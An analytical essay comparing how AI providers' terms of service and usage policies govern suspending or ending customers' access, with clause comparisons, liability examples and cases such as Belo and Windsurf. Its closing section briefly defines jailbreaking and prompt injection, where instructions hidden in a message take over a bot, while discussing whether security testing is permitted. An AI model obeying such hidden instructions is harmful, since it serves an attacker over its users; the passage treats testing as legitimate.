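# Terms of service and usage policies as the working rules for cutting off access to AI

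## What cutting off an AI system means and which documents govern it

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, shut down more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, without telling the firm which rule it had allegedly broken. The suspension was a false positive, and Anthropic later restored the accounts, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*.

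Access to an AI system usually rests on a contract between a provider, the company that develops the model and offers access to it, and a customer, which may be an organisation or a person. The provider sets the conditions in its terms of service and attaches a usage policy, which lists prohibited and restricted uses. Many customers build the model into their own products, and the people who use those products are end users. When a provider believes that someone has broken the conditions, it can suspend or end their access, and it normally does so on its own authority, without a court order or statute requiring it. Governments also have some powers to take AI systems away, but for an ordinary customer, the rules that govern access are in the provider's own documents.

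### From a blocked answer to a withdrawn model

The mildest kind of cut-off is a block on a single output. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, automatic safeguards may stop or limit particular answers, and running into one "does not by itself indicate a violation". A user whose question about a toxin is blocked loses that answer but is not being accused of breaking the policy.

The next level up is sanctions against the user. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users and to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Throttling and limiting leave the account open but slow it down or restrict what it can do. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a survey of 30 developers, Kevin Klyman (2024) lists query caps and account bans as examples of such sanctions.

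Suspension and termination are legally different, even though an employee who cannot log in may not be able to tell which has happened. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a suspension can cover all or part of the service, but the contract remains in force and Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to restore access once the cause is resolved. Termination ends the contract and all access under it. Termination for a breach requires 30 days' notice, while suspension requires none, so a business that loses access overnight has most likely been suspended.

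The list runs from mild to severe, but Anthropic does not promise to take the steps in order; it "may" take any of them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* (2026), a page from a service that tracks changes in such documents, dates the words "warn" and "limit" to the version that took effect on 12 November 2026. The policy therefore lists mild options that it did not list when Anthropic suspended Belo, but Anthropic still has no duty to try them first.

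Some cut-offs remove only part of a customer's access. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to end a customer's place in such a programme. The customer then keeps its ordinary account but loses a capability that may have been its reason for using the service. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow the company to remove a "GPT" (a customised version of ChatGPT that a user has built and shared) at any time, for any reason and without notice.

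Withdrawing a model differs from cutting off a single customer because it takes the model away from everyone or from a whole class of users. The US government directive to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is an example. A customer cut off for its conduct can dispute the facts, but its competitors keep their access in the meantime. It can switch to another provider. If Anthropic banned it, however, it can't switch to another Claude model, because Anthropic's policy also prohibits getting around a ban through a new or borrowed account. A customer that loses a withdrawn model has no conduct to defend and can often move to the same provider's other models.

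The two are hard to tell apart when a provider changes who may buy. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, published in September 2025, barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the company operates. Companies in China already had no access, but Anthropic said it was concerned, RTÉ reported, that some groups kept getting in through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The policy change in effect withdrew Anthropic's services from a class of companies, and a subsidiary in Singapore could lose its account even if it had followed every rule on use.

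### Who holds the switch

Suppose a hospital uses software that a small firm built on Claude, and the firm buys Claude through Amazon's cloud. At least four parties can cut off someone's access: Amazon, Anthropic, the software firm and the hospital. Amazon hosts and manages the model on its Bedrock platform, as Google does on Vertex AI, and customers there must follow the cloud company's policies as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic's Usage Policy covers customers who come through a cloud company or reseller, and the end users of their products. The software firm can close the hospital's account. The hospital's administrator can probably remove a single doctor; OpenAI, for example, gives administrators of its business workspaces this power.

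A customer can lose access because of a problem above or below it in this chain. Anthropic holds the customer responsible for all activity under its account and may suspend the customer when any end user breaks the rules, so one doctor's misuse could in principle take the software away from every hospital that bought it. Anthropic may also suspend customers it can no longer serve because a vendor it depends on has cut it off. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* included a narrower remedy, which let OpenAI suspend one end user and leave the customer's account running.

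When a customer uses Claude on Bedrock or Vertex, Anthropic generally has no access to the inputs and outputs. The exception is a group it calls Covered Models, for which it may keep and review the data. For other models on those platforms, Anthropic may be unable to see breaches of its own usage policy.

All of this assumes a hosted model, one that runs on servers the customer does not own. Every request goes to a machine that Anthropic, Amazon or Google controls, and a cut-off means that the machine stops responding. But anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it on their own hardware without contacting the developer. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey, 12 openly released the weights of their main models. Such developers often write use restrictions into a copyright licence. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing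 models, carried the licence that Meta wrote for its Llama 2 model.

A developer that ends such a licence gains a legal claim, but it has to find the user and enforce the claim while the model keeps working. OpenAI faces the same limit with software that customers install on their own systems. When the contract ends, the customer "must permanently delete" every copy, and OpenAI has to rely on the customer to do it.

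### How the documents fit together

A customer can read the whole usage policy and still miss the rule under which it loses its account. Anthropic's documents illustrate why. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) covers individuals on the company's free and personal plans.

The Commercial Terms apply to businesses and developers. They make the Usage Policy, the Supported Regions Policy and the Service Specific Terms part of the contract, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Breaking any of the three is therefore a breach of contract and a ground for suspension.

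The main terms set out what Anthropic may do to the customer and include a few prohibitions, such as the ban on using Claude to build a competing product. The Usage Policy covers how Claude may be used. The Supported Regions Policy covers where a customer is and, since 2025, who owns it. The Service Specific Terms add conditions for particular products and override the main terms where the two conflict. For example, if Anthropic has promised not to retain a customer's data, the clause on Covered Models in the Service Specific Terms overrides that promise for those models. OpenAI's service terms take precedence in the same way.

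A business can agree to a 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement without signing anything, by clicking a button, accepting an order form or simply using the services. The order form records what a particular customer is buying, and larger customers have some chance to negotiate it. When Anthropic sells through Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, the terms attach to the order the version of the policies in force on the order's start date. An ordinary online customer, however, has to keep up with changes to a policy that Anthropic calls a "living document" in its *Usage policy update*.

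Negotiated terms can also loosen the public rules, so the same use of the same model can breach one customer's terms but not another's. Anthropic may agree to different use restrictions with certain government customers. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) kept express permissions in existing agreements in force.

### From approval in advance to monitoring afterwards

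Before cutting off access became the main way to enforce these rules, OpenAI relied much more on deciding who could get access. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and, a year later, a process called "App Review", in which developers submitted their applications to OpenAI.

The company removed its barriers to access in stages. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for GPT-3, its language model at the time, and credited progress with its safeguards. On 25 October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application. On 9 November 2022 it dropped registration and said that it would use "a combination of automated and manual methods" to look for violations. A developer's forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, records the company's reasoning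 that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less friction at the start.

The second reason is easy to believe. The first is harder to judge because advance review and monitoring catch different things. A reviewer sees what a developer plans to build, while monitoring shows what people do with it, including things the developer never planned. The change clearly affected when customers encounter the rules. Under App Review, the provider could reject a doubtful idea before the developer spent much on it. Under monitoring, the developer builds first, and the provider's strongest response is to take away access that a business already depends on.

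Providers have since brought back prior review for some uses. From 20 November 2026 OpenAI requires its approval before anyone uses its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes, and before a platform gives third parties direct access to its models. Anthropic has similar verification programmes for sensitive cyber and biological work. Other users can start without prior review, and the provider can cut off their access later.

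### Private rules that work like law

A provider writes general rules for a very large number of people, watches for breaches and punishes them, much as a state does with a statute. In a 2024 survey of 30 developers, Klyman counted 127 distinct use restrictions. He found that developers alone decide which uses are acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce their rules. At the time, neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the US government required developers to enforce their policies. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, however, required providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service.

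In law, though, the terms are only a contract. In *Digital constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor (2016) explains that courts treat social media users as consumers who accepted an offer, and that constitutional rights such as due process bind states, not companies. A user who dislikes how a platform governs can do little except leave. Suzor compared terms of service to constitutions that grant power but rarely limit it.

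Judging such power requires a standard that does not depend on whether a contract permits the act. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller offered one in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He told the story of a king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, each showing something that law needs, as Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) explains. According to *Declaring Law* (2025), rules have to be general, published, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, fairly stable, possible to obey, and administered in line with their purpose. In his table of contents, Fuller calls the last requirement "Congruence between Official Action and Declared Rule".

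Five of the eight bear most directly on a cut-off. A rule is *published* if the customer could have found it before acting, and *clear* if the customer could have told whether a planned use would break it. It is *stable* if it does not change faster than customers can adapt, and *prospective* if a new version does not apply to what they did under the old one. It is *applied as written* if the provider acts on the rule it published. On the reported facts, Belo's case fails the last test because Anthropic suspended a firm that had not broken its published policy.

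Fuller was writing about states, so one can fairly ask whether his tests apply to commercial contracts. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) gives some support for extending them, since it includes protection against abuses of "public and private power" in what legal institutions should offer ordinary people. Suzor extended them in detail, reading the terms of the fifteen largest English-language social media platforms and examining limits on the platform's power, procedures for closing accounts, transparency, rule changes and dispute handling.

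The platforms did badly. Most reserved the right to close an account at any time, usually for any reason or none. All could change their terms unilaterally, and only about half accepted some responsibility for telling users about changes. None set up a formal internal process for disputes. Suzor also asked for things Fuller doesn't list separately, including meaningful consent and an appeal to someone independent, and a customer in Belo's position would want the appeal most.

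His evidence is limited because he studied contracts rather than the decisions platforms made under them, and a platform with a sweeping clause may use it sparingly. His sample was also mostly American, and he had in mind individual users who could not negotiate their terms. Celeste (2018) found such serious shortcomings in social media terms that he concluded they have no constitutional role at present, though he thought they might come to have one.

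Some business customers of an AI provider can negotiate, and many can switch to a competitor without losing touch with friends, which was the main obstacle to leaving Facebook. They have also agreed to a contract that either side may end for convenience, in Anthropic's case on 30 days' notice. Fuller's tests therefore cannot show that a customer has a right to be served. The tests apply most strongly when a provider cuts someone off immediately and cites a broken rule.

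A provider shouldn't aim for a perfect score either. Suzor accepted that there are legitimate reasons to keep some decisions unpredictable, and detecting misuse is an obvious one. If a provider published exactly what makes its classifiers (the models that score accounts for signs of prohibited use) flag an account, it would help honest customers stay within the rules, but it would also help everyone else break them undetected.

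## Reading the suspension and termination clauses

Anthropic was wrong to suspend Belo, but it may not have broken its contract. Its current business terms let it suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the rules, and a reasonable belief can be mistaken. A customer's grounds for objecting therefore depend on the exact wording of the suspension clause, which is usually a paragraph or two near the end of the contract.

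### The parts of a clause

A cut-off clause can have up to seven parts. The trigger is the event or conduct that allows the provider to act, and the standard of belief is how sure the provider must be that it has happened. Notice is what the provider must tell the customer, and when. The cure period is the time the customer has to fix the problem and keep its access. Scope is how much of the service the provider may take away, and restoration is what it must do to give access back. Liability is what it owes the customer for any loss. Providers often leave out some of these parts, and the omission nearly always benefits them. Without a cure period, for example, a customer can lose access over a problem it could have fixed in an hour.

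Anthropic lists five kinds of trigger in its suspension clause:

- a risk to the services or an attack on them
- a breach, by the customer or any of its users, of the law, of Anthropic's policies or of the ban on competing products
- a legal prohibition on serving the customer
- a material increase in the cost of providing the services
- a vendor cutting off something that Anthropic needs in order to serve the customer

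Anthropic may suspend "any portion or all" of the services if it reasonably believes or determines that any of the first four triggers applies, or if the vendor has actually acted, as the last trigger requires. The customer has no cure period.

The suspension clause requires Anthropic to use reasonable efforts to give written notice, and to resume service, "as soon as reasonably possible after" the cause of the suspension "is cured". The placement of the commas makes this timing seem to apply to the notice as well as the resumption, so Anthropic could argue that it need not write to the customer until the problem is over. That can't have been the intent, since a customer can't cure a breach it hasn't heard of, but the clause contains no earlier deadline for notice. The duty to restore access also covers only causes that are "curable", and the clause sets no date by which a suspension must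 end.

A separate billing clause lets Anthropic suspend or terminate for late payment. Anthropic's duties on notice and restoration cover only a "Service Suspension" for one of the five triggers above, so a customer cut off over an unpaid invoice can't rely on them.

### Five sets of terms compared

OpenAI has separate contracts for businesses and individuals. The table below uses the wording of a 2025 version of the business agreement, numbered 050125. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). The passages quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* match the 2025 text where the two overlap. ConductAtlas' AI-generated summary lists the same three grounds for suspension, except that the third is preventing "harm" where the 2025 text has "Security Emergency". A customer should check which term its own copy uses, because "harm" is much broader. For individuals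 outside Europe, the contract is OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026).

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* requires developers who use Google's models through the Gemini API to accept both those terms and the company's general terms for APIs. The suspension clause is in the general terms, and the table follows the wording in Google (2021). The last column comes from *Terms of Service* (2026), the contract between SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) and business users of the Grok models.

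| | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, business (2025) | OpenAI, consumer | Google, APIs | SpaceXSI, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers for suspension | Security risk; breach; illegality; higher cost; vendor's withdrawal | Legal requirement; breach; "Security Emergency" | Breach; legal requirement; use that "could cause risk or harm" | Breach | Payment 15 days late; material breach; fraud, misuse or illegality; possible harm to systems or other customers |
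| Standard of belief | "reasonably believes or determines" | None: the trigger must have occurred | "if we determine" | "reasonably believe" | "reasonably determines" |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts, timing unclear | Reasonable efforts in advance, unless going without is reasonably necessary | None promised | None required | Implied by the cure period |
| Chance to cure first | None | None | None | None | At least 2 business days, with exceptions |
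| Scope | Any part or all of the services | Any limit or suspension; narrow tailoring in a Security Emergency | Suspension, termination or deletion of the account | Access to the APIs | Access to the services |
| Restoration | Reasonable efforts once the cause is cured | Reasonable efforts once OpenAI verifies the fix | Appeal to the support team | Not in this clause | At SpaceXSI's conditions, including its costs |
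| Termination | 30 days' notice, with or without a breach; at once if service is illegal | Material breach not cured in 30 days; insolvency | Same triggers as suspension | Not in this clause | 30 days' notice in "sole discretion"; material breach not cured in 30 days; insolvency |
| Liability for a suspension | None | Capped at 12 months' fees, no indirect loss | Capped at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more; no indirect loss | Not in this clause | None |

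SpaceXSI is the only one of these providers that promises time to fix a problem before a suspension. The two-day period does not apply to illegal activity, urgent security risks or repeated material violations. An earlier section of the contract also lets SpaceXSI respond to a suspected violation "without prior notice and in its sole discretion" by blocking inputs or outputs or taking "any other remedial action it deems appropriate". If a suspension counts as remedial action, SpaceXSI can suspend access over any suspected violation without waiting two days.

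In its consumer terms, OpenAI promises advance notice before it closes a free account that has been idle for over a year. It makes no such promise to paying users it accuses of a violation, even though they have much more to lose.

### Why providers suspend first

Anthropic can end a contract over a material breach only if it gives 30 days' notice describing the breach and the customer doesn't fix the problem in that time. But it can suspend the customer the same day if it reasonably believes the breach has occurred. The contract then stays in force, but the customer receives no service until the cause is fixed.

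Anthropic can also suspend a customer and give notice of termination in the same email, so the 30-day notice period runs while the customer is locked out. That period is meant to give a business time to move to another provider, and a suspension takes that time away. Anthropic can terminate immediately only when it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving the customer.

OpenAI's business terms moved toward quick suspension and slower termination. The older text let OpenAI suspend or terminate for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, but required it to make reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the issue first. The 2025 text lets OpenAI suspend for a single violation of any size, with no chance to resolve it beforehand. Termination became harder, requiring either an insolvency or a material breach that the customer has failed to cure in 30 days. In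 customers' favor, OpenAI also dropped a broad trigger, any "credible risk of harm or liability", and promised to help restore access.

Under the same 2025 agreement, when a customer's end user breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user, and may do so itself if the customer fails to act promptly. But the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to try this before suspending the customer.

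How a cut-off is classified also affects who keeps the money. If SpaceXSI ends a contract at its own discretion, it refunds the prepaid fees for the unused period. If it ends the contract for a breach, it keeps the prepaid fees and can collect any unpaid minimum commitment. Fees continue to accrue during a suspension, so a customer that had prepaid for a year and was suspended for the last three months would have paid for all twelve. The customer might also lose its files, since SpaceXSI accepts no duty to keep customer data during a suspension beyond what the law or the contract requires. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, unpaid minimum commitments similarly fall due at once on termination, unless the customer terminates for cause.

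Providers can accept tighter suspension clauses. In the version of its terms that US federal purchasing officials approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI gave up policy violations as a ground for suspension. It can still suspend service because of a legal requirement or a Security Emergency, but only "for so long as reasonably necessary" to deal with the cause. This sets no fixed end date, but it gives the customer a basis for contesting a long suspension. OpenAI must also keep providing the service during any contract dispute.

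### What the provider has to believe

Under a "reasonably believes" clause, the provider must hold the belief and have decent grounds for it. Suppose a classifier flags a toxicology company's account, and an employee reads several of the conversations and wrongly concludes that the company is trying to make a nerve agent. The belief is false but may well be reasonable. If nobody had read the conversations and the provider knew that half of the classifier's flags were false positives, the belief would be much harder to defend as reasonable. A dispute over the clause is therefore about what evidence the provider had at the time and how carefully it investigated.

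"If we determine" sets a lower standard. On its face, OpenAI needs only to have reached a conclusion, and the consumer terms don't say how well reasoned that conclusion must be. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, have the same triggers for breach, legal compliance and risk, but the company must determine that they apply while "acting reasonably and objectively". It must also make reasonable efforts to warn these users before a termination so that they can export their data, with exceptions for cases such as likely harm.

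A provider that may act at its "sole discretion" doesn't need to believe anything about the customer. The phrase's effect depends on what it allows the provider to do, though it sounds like the harshest of the three. SpaceXSI's discretionary termination comes with 30 days' notice and a refund, and the customer can also leave on 30 days' notice. Anthropic has nearly the same power without the phrase, because it may terminate for convenience. The phrase matters much more in SpaceXSI's clause on remedial action, which includes neither the notice nor the refund.

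OpenAI's 2025 business agreement sets a stricter condition for suspension than any of these. OpenAI may suspend if "Customer violates" the agreement or its policies, and the clause doesn't mention belief. Read literally, it gives OpenAI no right to suspend over a false positive, however careful the investigation was. A firm in Belo's position would have a stronger complaint under that agreement than under Anthropic's, where it would have to show that the mistake was unreasonable. Under either agreement, the provider suspends access first and the dispute comes later, and the law may add duties of good faith that aren't in the contract.

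Requiring a company to judge reasonably does little to limit suspensions when the grounds for them are broad. Under the European terms, OpenAI must be reasonable and objective in deciding whether a person's use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. But many ordinary uses could cause some risk to someone, so a reasonable employee could reach that conclusion about almost any account. Anthropic's breach clause is more demanding in this respect, because Anthropic must believe that the person breached a particular rule.

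### Triggers that have nothing to do with safety

A customer can lose access through no action of its own. For example, Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that serving that customer would materially increase the cost of providing the services. Anthropic can also respond to rising costs by raising its published prices or terminating for convenience, but both require 30 days' notice. The cost trigger lets it suspend access immediately. The terms do not define "material", and the customer has no breach to cure. Neither OpenAI's 2025 agreement nor SpaceXSI's suspension clause contains an equivalent.

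The vendor trigger is easier to defend, since it would be strange to require a provider to supply what it no longer has. But the clause applies regardless of fault, so the customer bears the whole loss even if Anthropic caused the problem, for example by failing to pay the vendor.

Copyright claims can also lead OpenAI to end a contract. If it reasonably believes that its services are likely to face an infringement claim, OpenAI must first try to secure the right to continue the service or change it. If neither is commercially practicable, it may end the contract and refund prepaid amounts for unused services. Nearly all providers can cut off access for late payment. Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* allow suspension or termination as soon as fees are past due, while SpaceXSI waits until a payment is 15 days late.

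A case from 2025 shows how competition between AI companies can lead to a customer losing access. In June, Anthropic cut off nearly all the direct Claude capacity of Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. That same week, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf could still offer some access to Claude through other companies that hosted the model.

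Anthropic did not publicly accuse Windsurf of breaking a rule. Under Anthropic's current standard terms, a customer's possible sale to a rival is not a ground for suspension, and neither is a shortage of computing power unless it makes the service materially more expensive to provide. Termination for convenience takes 30 days. Windsurf's contract isn't public, so Anthropic may have had more freedom under it to reduce capacity. Still, the episode shows that a business can lose most of its supply within a week over a pending deal, which in this case never closed.

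On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with its own models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms by using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry. Anthropic agreed to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

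Anthropic accused OpenAI, unlike Windsurf, of breaching its terms. Those terms prohibit customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service", which covers more than training a rival model. OpenAI's own rule is narrower and bans using outputs to develop competing AI models, with an exception for certain permitted uses. In this case, it was hard to say where evaluating a competitor's model ended and building a competing product began. Anthropic made that decision about its closest rival, days before the rival's biggest launch of the year, so it was hardly neutral, though it may have been right on the facts.

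### Ending an open-weight licence

Suspension and termination work differently when the customer has the model's weights. Meta cannot suspend a Llama 2 user's access, because it has no service to switch off. Under the licence, Meta may terminate if the user breaches any term, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. The licence also ends automatically for a company that files a lawsuit claiming that Llama infringes its intellectual property.

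Once the licence ends, Meta can sue for breach of contract and perhaps for copyright infringement, though it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. The threat of a lawsuit has some force against a company with investors, auditors and customers who ask about its licences, but very little against an anonymous person with a copy on a private machine. The end of the licence also gives Meta grounds to ask a website or cloud company to stop hosting the user's copy.

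OpenAI has more practical control over the software it lets customers install. It can end the licence for that software by giving written notice, without showing a breach. Customers may use the software only with OpenAI's services, so closing an account removes most of the software's value even if the customer never deletes it.

### What a wrongly suspended firm could recover

Suppose a firm pays a provider $5,000 a month, and the provider suspends it by mistake for two working days. If 60 employees can't work without the model, they lose 16 hours each. At $50 an hour, the firm pays them 60 × 16 × $50 = $48,000 for no work. In practice, some of them would find something else to do, so this is an upper estimate.

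Anthropic's terms limit its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which here come to $60,000. The cap alone would not reduce the firm's claim. At $24,000 a day, the firm's losses would exceed the cap only after two and a half days. A newer customer that had paid for only four months would reach its cap sooner, at $20,000.

The exclusion of indirect loss limits the firm's claim more. Direct loss is roughly what anyone would expect to follow from the breach, while indirect loss depends on the customer's particular circumstances. The firm could argue that idle wages are a direct result of taking away a tool that people use for work. Anthropic would answer that the firm would have paid those wages anyway and that its real loss was the work. The exclusion lists lost "production", along with lost profits, revenue and the cost of buying a substitute. If Anthropic wins,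 the firm is left with something like a two-day refund, about $333 on a flat monthly fee. If the firm pays by usage, it has nothing to claim back because it used nothing on those days.

Under the suspension clause, Anthropic has "no liability" for any consequence of a Service Suspension. If Anthropic reasonably believed that the firm was breaking the rules, the clause covers the suspension and the firm recovers nothing, even if the belief was wrong. The firm's best argument is that the belief was unreasonable, and that the waiver does not apply because a suspension without a valid trigger is not a "Service Suspension" as the contract defines the term. Even if that argument succeeds, the firm still has to get past the exclusion and the cap.

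The firm would do better under OpenAI's 2025 business agreement. The cap is again $60,000 and indirect losses are excluded, but the agreement has no separate waiver for suspensions. If the firm never violated anything and neither of the other triggers applied, OpenAI had no right to suspend it, and the firm can claim whatever part of the $48,000 counts as direct loss. Neither the cap nor the exclusion applies if OpenAI was grossly negligent or deliberately acted wrongly. Anthropic's limits have no such written exception, although they apply only as far as the law permits.

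With SpaceXSI, the firm could have to pay for the mistake. SpaceXSI may suspend access "without liability", and the firm still owes its fees for the two days. SpaceXSI may also require the firm to reimburse the costs of suspension and reinstatement before restoring access.

The cheapest arrangement carries the most risk. If the 60 employees had each used a personal ChatGPT account at $20 a month, OpenAI would owe each of them at most $240, a year's fees, and the lost hours would be the employer's loss rather than theirs. Prepayment adds to the risk for any OpenAI customer. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* allow the company, within the limits of the law, to suspend or terminate a customer's credit balance along with its access, so a firm that had bought $10,000 of credit might be unable to spend it.

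## Judging whether a prohibition is clear enough to follow

Because customers can recover so little after a wrongful suspension, they have good reason to check beforehand whether a planned use breaks the usage policy. This is easy for some bans. OpenAI prohibits "real money gambling", so a firm building a cash poker game can tell that the ban applies. Other bans are so vague that two careful lawyers could give the same customer different advice.

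Loose wording has also become riskier for Anthropic's customers. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 with the one before it. Anthropic used to act "if we learn" that someone had violated the policy, and may now act "if we suspect that you may have violated" it. A business customer could reply that its contract still requires a reasonable belief, but when a rule's scope is unclear, it is easy to suspect, even reasonably, that someone may have broken it.

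### Where the wording leaves readers guessing

Lawyers call a word open-textured when it clearly covers some cases but leaves many others in doubt. Anthropic bans "deceptive or misleading information" about any person, organisation or event. This clearly covers a forged quotation, and it might cover a press release that gives only a company's flattering results. Anthropic also bans "false or misleading information" on medical, health and science issues, without mentioning intent or harm, so the ban could apply to a student who misreads a study and posts a wrong summary.

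Providers sometimes clarify a vague term outside the policy that uses it. Anthropic now bans "sustained and needless" abuse of its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that the company means extreme, repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, and that the rule doesn't cover ordinary frustration, pushback or research on models. This explanation would reassure most people who have sworn at a chatbot, but the policy doesn't include it.

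A catch-all covers whatever the drafters did not think to list. OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity". "Illegal" is clearer than "harmful" because users can look up the statutes that define what is illegal, while "harmful" has no comparable source. Anthropic's usage policy also has a catch-all, but it is limited to violations of "applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction".

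Risk clauses, such as OpenAI's "could cause risk or harm", are even looser. They cover what might happen, so users can't prove they complied by showing that no harm has occurred. A locksmith who has used ChatGPT for a year to write lessons on opening locks, with no burglary resulting, has not shown that the lessons couldn't cause one.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access when no rule has been broken, if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". Although the belief must be reasonable, the power isn't tied to any conduct, so customers have no rule to follow. Anthropic's usage policy has no such provision, but Anthropic can reach the same result more slowly by using its right to terminate for convenience.

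Finally, readers can't see who is exempt from a ban. OpenAI lists the factors it weighs when granting "case-by-case exceptions", including who the partner is and what safeguards it offers, but doesn't promise to publish the exceptions. A firm that sees a competitor doing something the policy seems to prohibit therefore can't tell whether the competitor has permission, is breaking the rules, or has read them correctly.

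### Rules precise enough to follow

Some of Anthropic's rules are precise. Rijo notes that the company's rules on high-risk recommendations used to list seven broad categories and now name 11 areas, plus six categories for machines that Claude controls. The employment area, for instance, includes "setting or changing shifts, hours, or pay".

A supermarket chain that has Claude propose next week's shifts can work out its duties from the text. A qualified person with the power to change the schedule must review it, and the chain must tell workers that AI was involved. The chain has neither duty if Claude merely applies its fixed formula for assigning shifts, without judging any individual. An insurer can likewise tell from the text that Claude may approve a claim in full without human review, where the law permits, but that a partial payment needs a reviewer because it is not "wholly favorable"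 to the customer.

OpenAI's rule is similar but much shorter. It prohibits automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", names employment as one such area, and extends the ban to steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or "other consequential interests". A supermarket would have to guess whether one worker's Tuesday shift is a consequential interest. Anthropic's rule also leaves some room for judgment. A reviewer must "meaningfully review" a recommendation, and it is unclear whether a manager who approves 400 schedules in an hour is doing so.

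Adding detail does not always make a rule clearer. In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote its rules on law enforcement because the old ones contained so many exceptions for office tools and analysis that readers sometimes had trouble telling what was permitted. Rules can also be hard to find. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that restrictions on fake accounts and fabricated news sites had been scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The company gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns.

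It left some overlap, though. The disinformation section still covers fake personas, and there Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The new section also covers fake personas but doesn't repeat the exemption. A satirist who runs a spoof ministry therefore has to rely on the new ban applying only to personas created to mislead people. That should be enough, but the satirist has to read both sections closely to find out.

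### Three uses on which informed readers would disagree

Suppose a reporter asks a model to collect a mayor's property records, company directorships, donors and social media posts, to see whether any donors won city contracts. Anthropic bans tracking people without their consent through their "online activities, communications, or associations", including by analysing data collected earlier. This ban arguably covers the reporter's request, but the same section does not prohibit journalism, "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above".

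The exception is better read as covering the reporter, whose purpose is to expose corruption. Tracking someone without consent is itself one of the things "prohibited above", so another reader could argue that the proviso cancels the exception, but then the exception would never apply. Yet Anthropic also bans compiling dossiers in order to "cause harm to the target", and a story that ends the mayor's career harms the mayor. If the reporter uses an AI agent to gather the material, Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* also bans profiles based on people's "personal circumstances". Those include large gambling debts, which may be the entire subject of the story.

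OpenAI's usage policy has no exception for journalism. It prohibits attempts to compromise people's privacy, including by profiling their "private or sensitive information without their authorization". Land records and company filings are public, so the reporter has a good argument that using them is allowed. But 50 public facts, put together, can reveal something the mayor had kept private, and people have argued for decades about whether collecting them invades privacy. OpenAI also bars evaluating individuals on their "social behavior" or "personal traits". Read literally, that would prohibit almost any profile of a politician. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend this, but the reporter has to trust that whoever reviews the account will agree.

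Anthropic's rules are clearer, at least on one point, for a security researcher who tests a model without being asked. They prohibit jailbreaking (wording a request to get around the model's safeguards) "without prior authorization". A researcher who tests, without permission, whether a cleverly written prompt gets Claude to explain how to make a poison is violating this rule, however good the motive. Counting how often Claude gets drug interactions wrong doesn't violate it, because the test doesn't bypass any safeguards.

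It is less clear whether the policy allows testing a product built on Claude. A bank whose customer service bot runs on Claude would be careless not to test it for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or message take over the bot. Anthropic's section on computer security permits research on systems that the researcher owns or operates, but its section on platform abuse requires Anthropic's authorisation for bypassing safeguards, including by prompt injection. The bank could argue that it is testing restrictions it wrote itself, and that the ban covers only the safeguards built into Anthropic's products. A stricter reader would say that any test of the bot also tests those safeguards.

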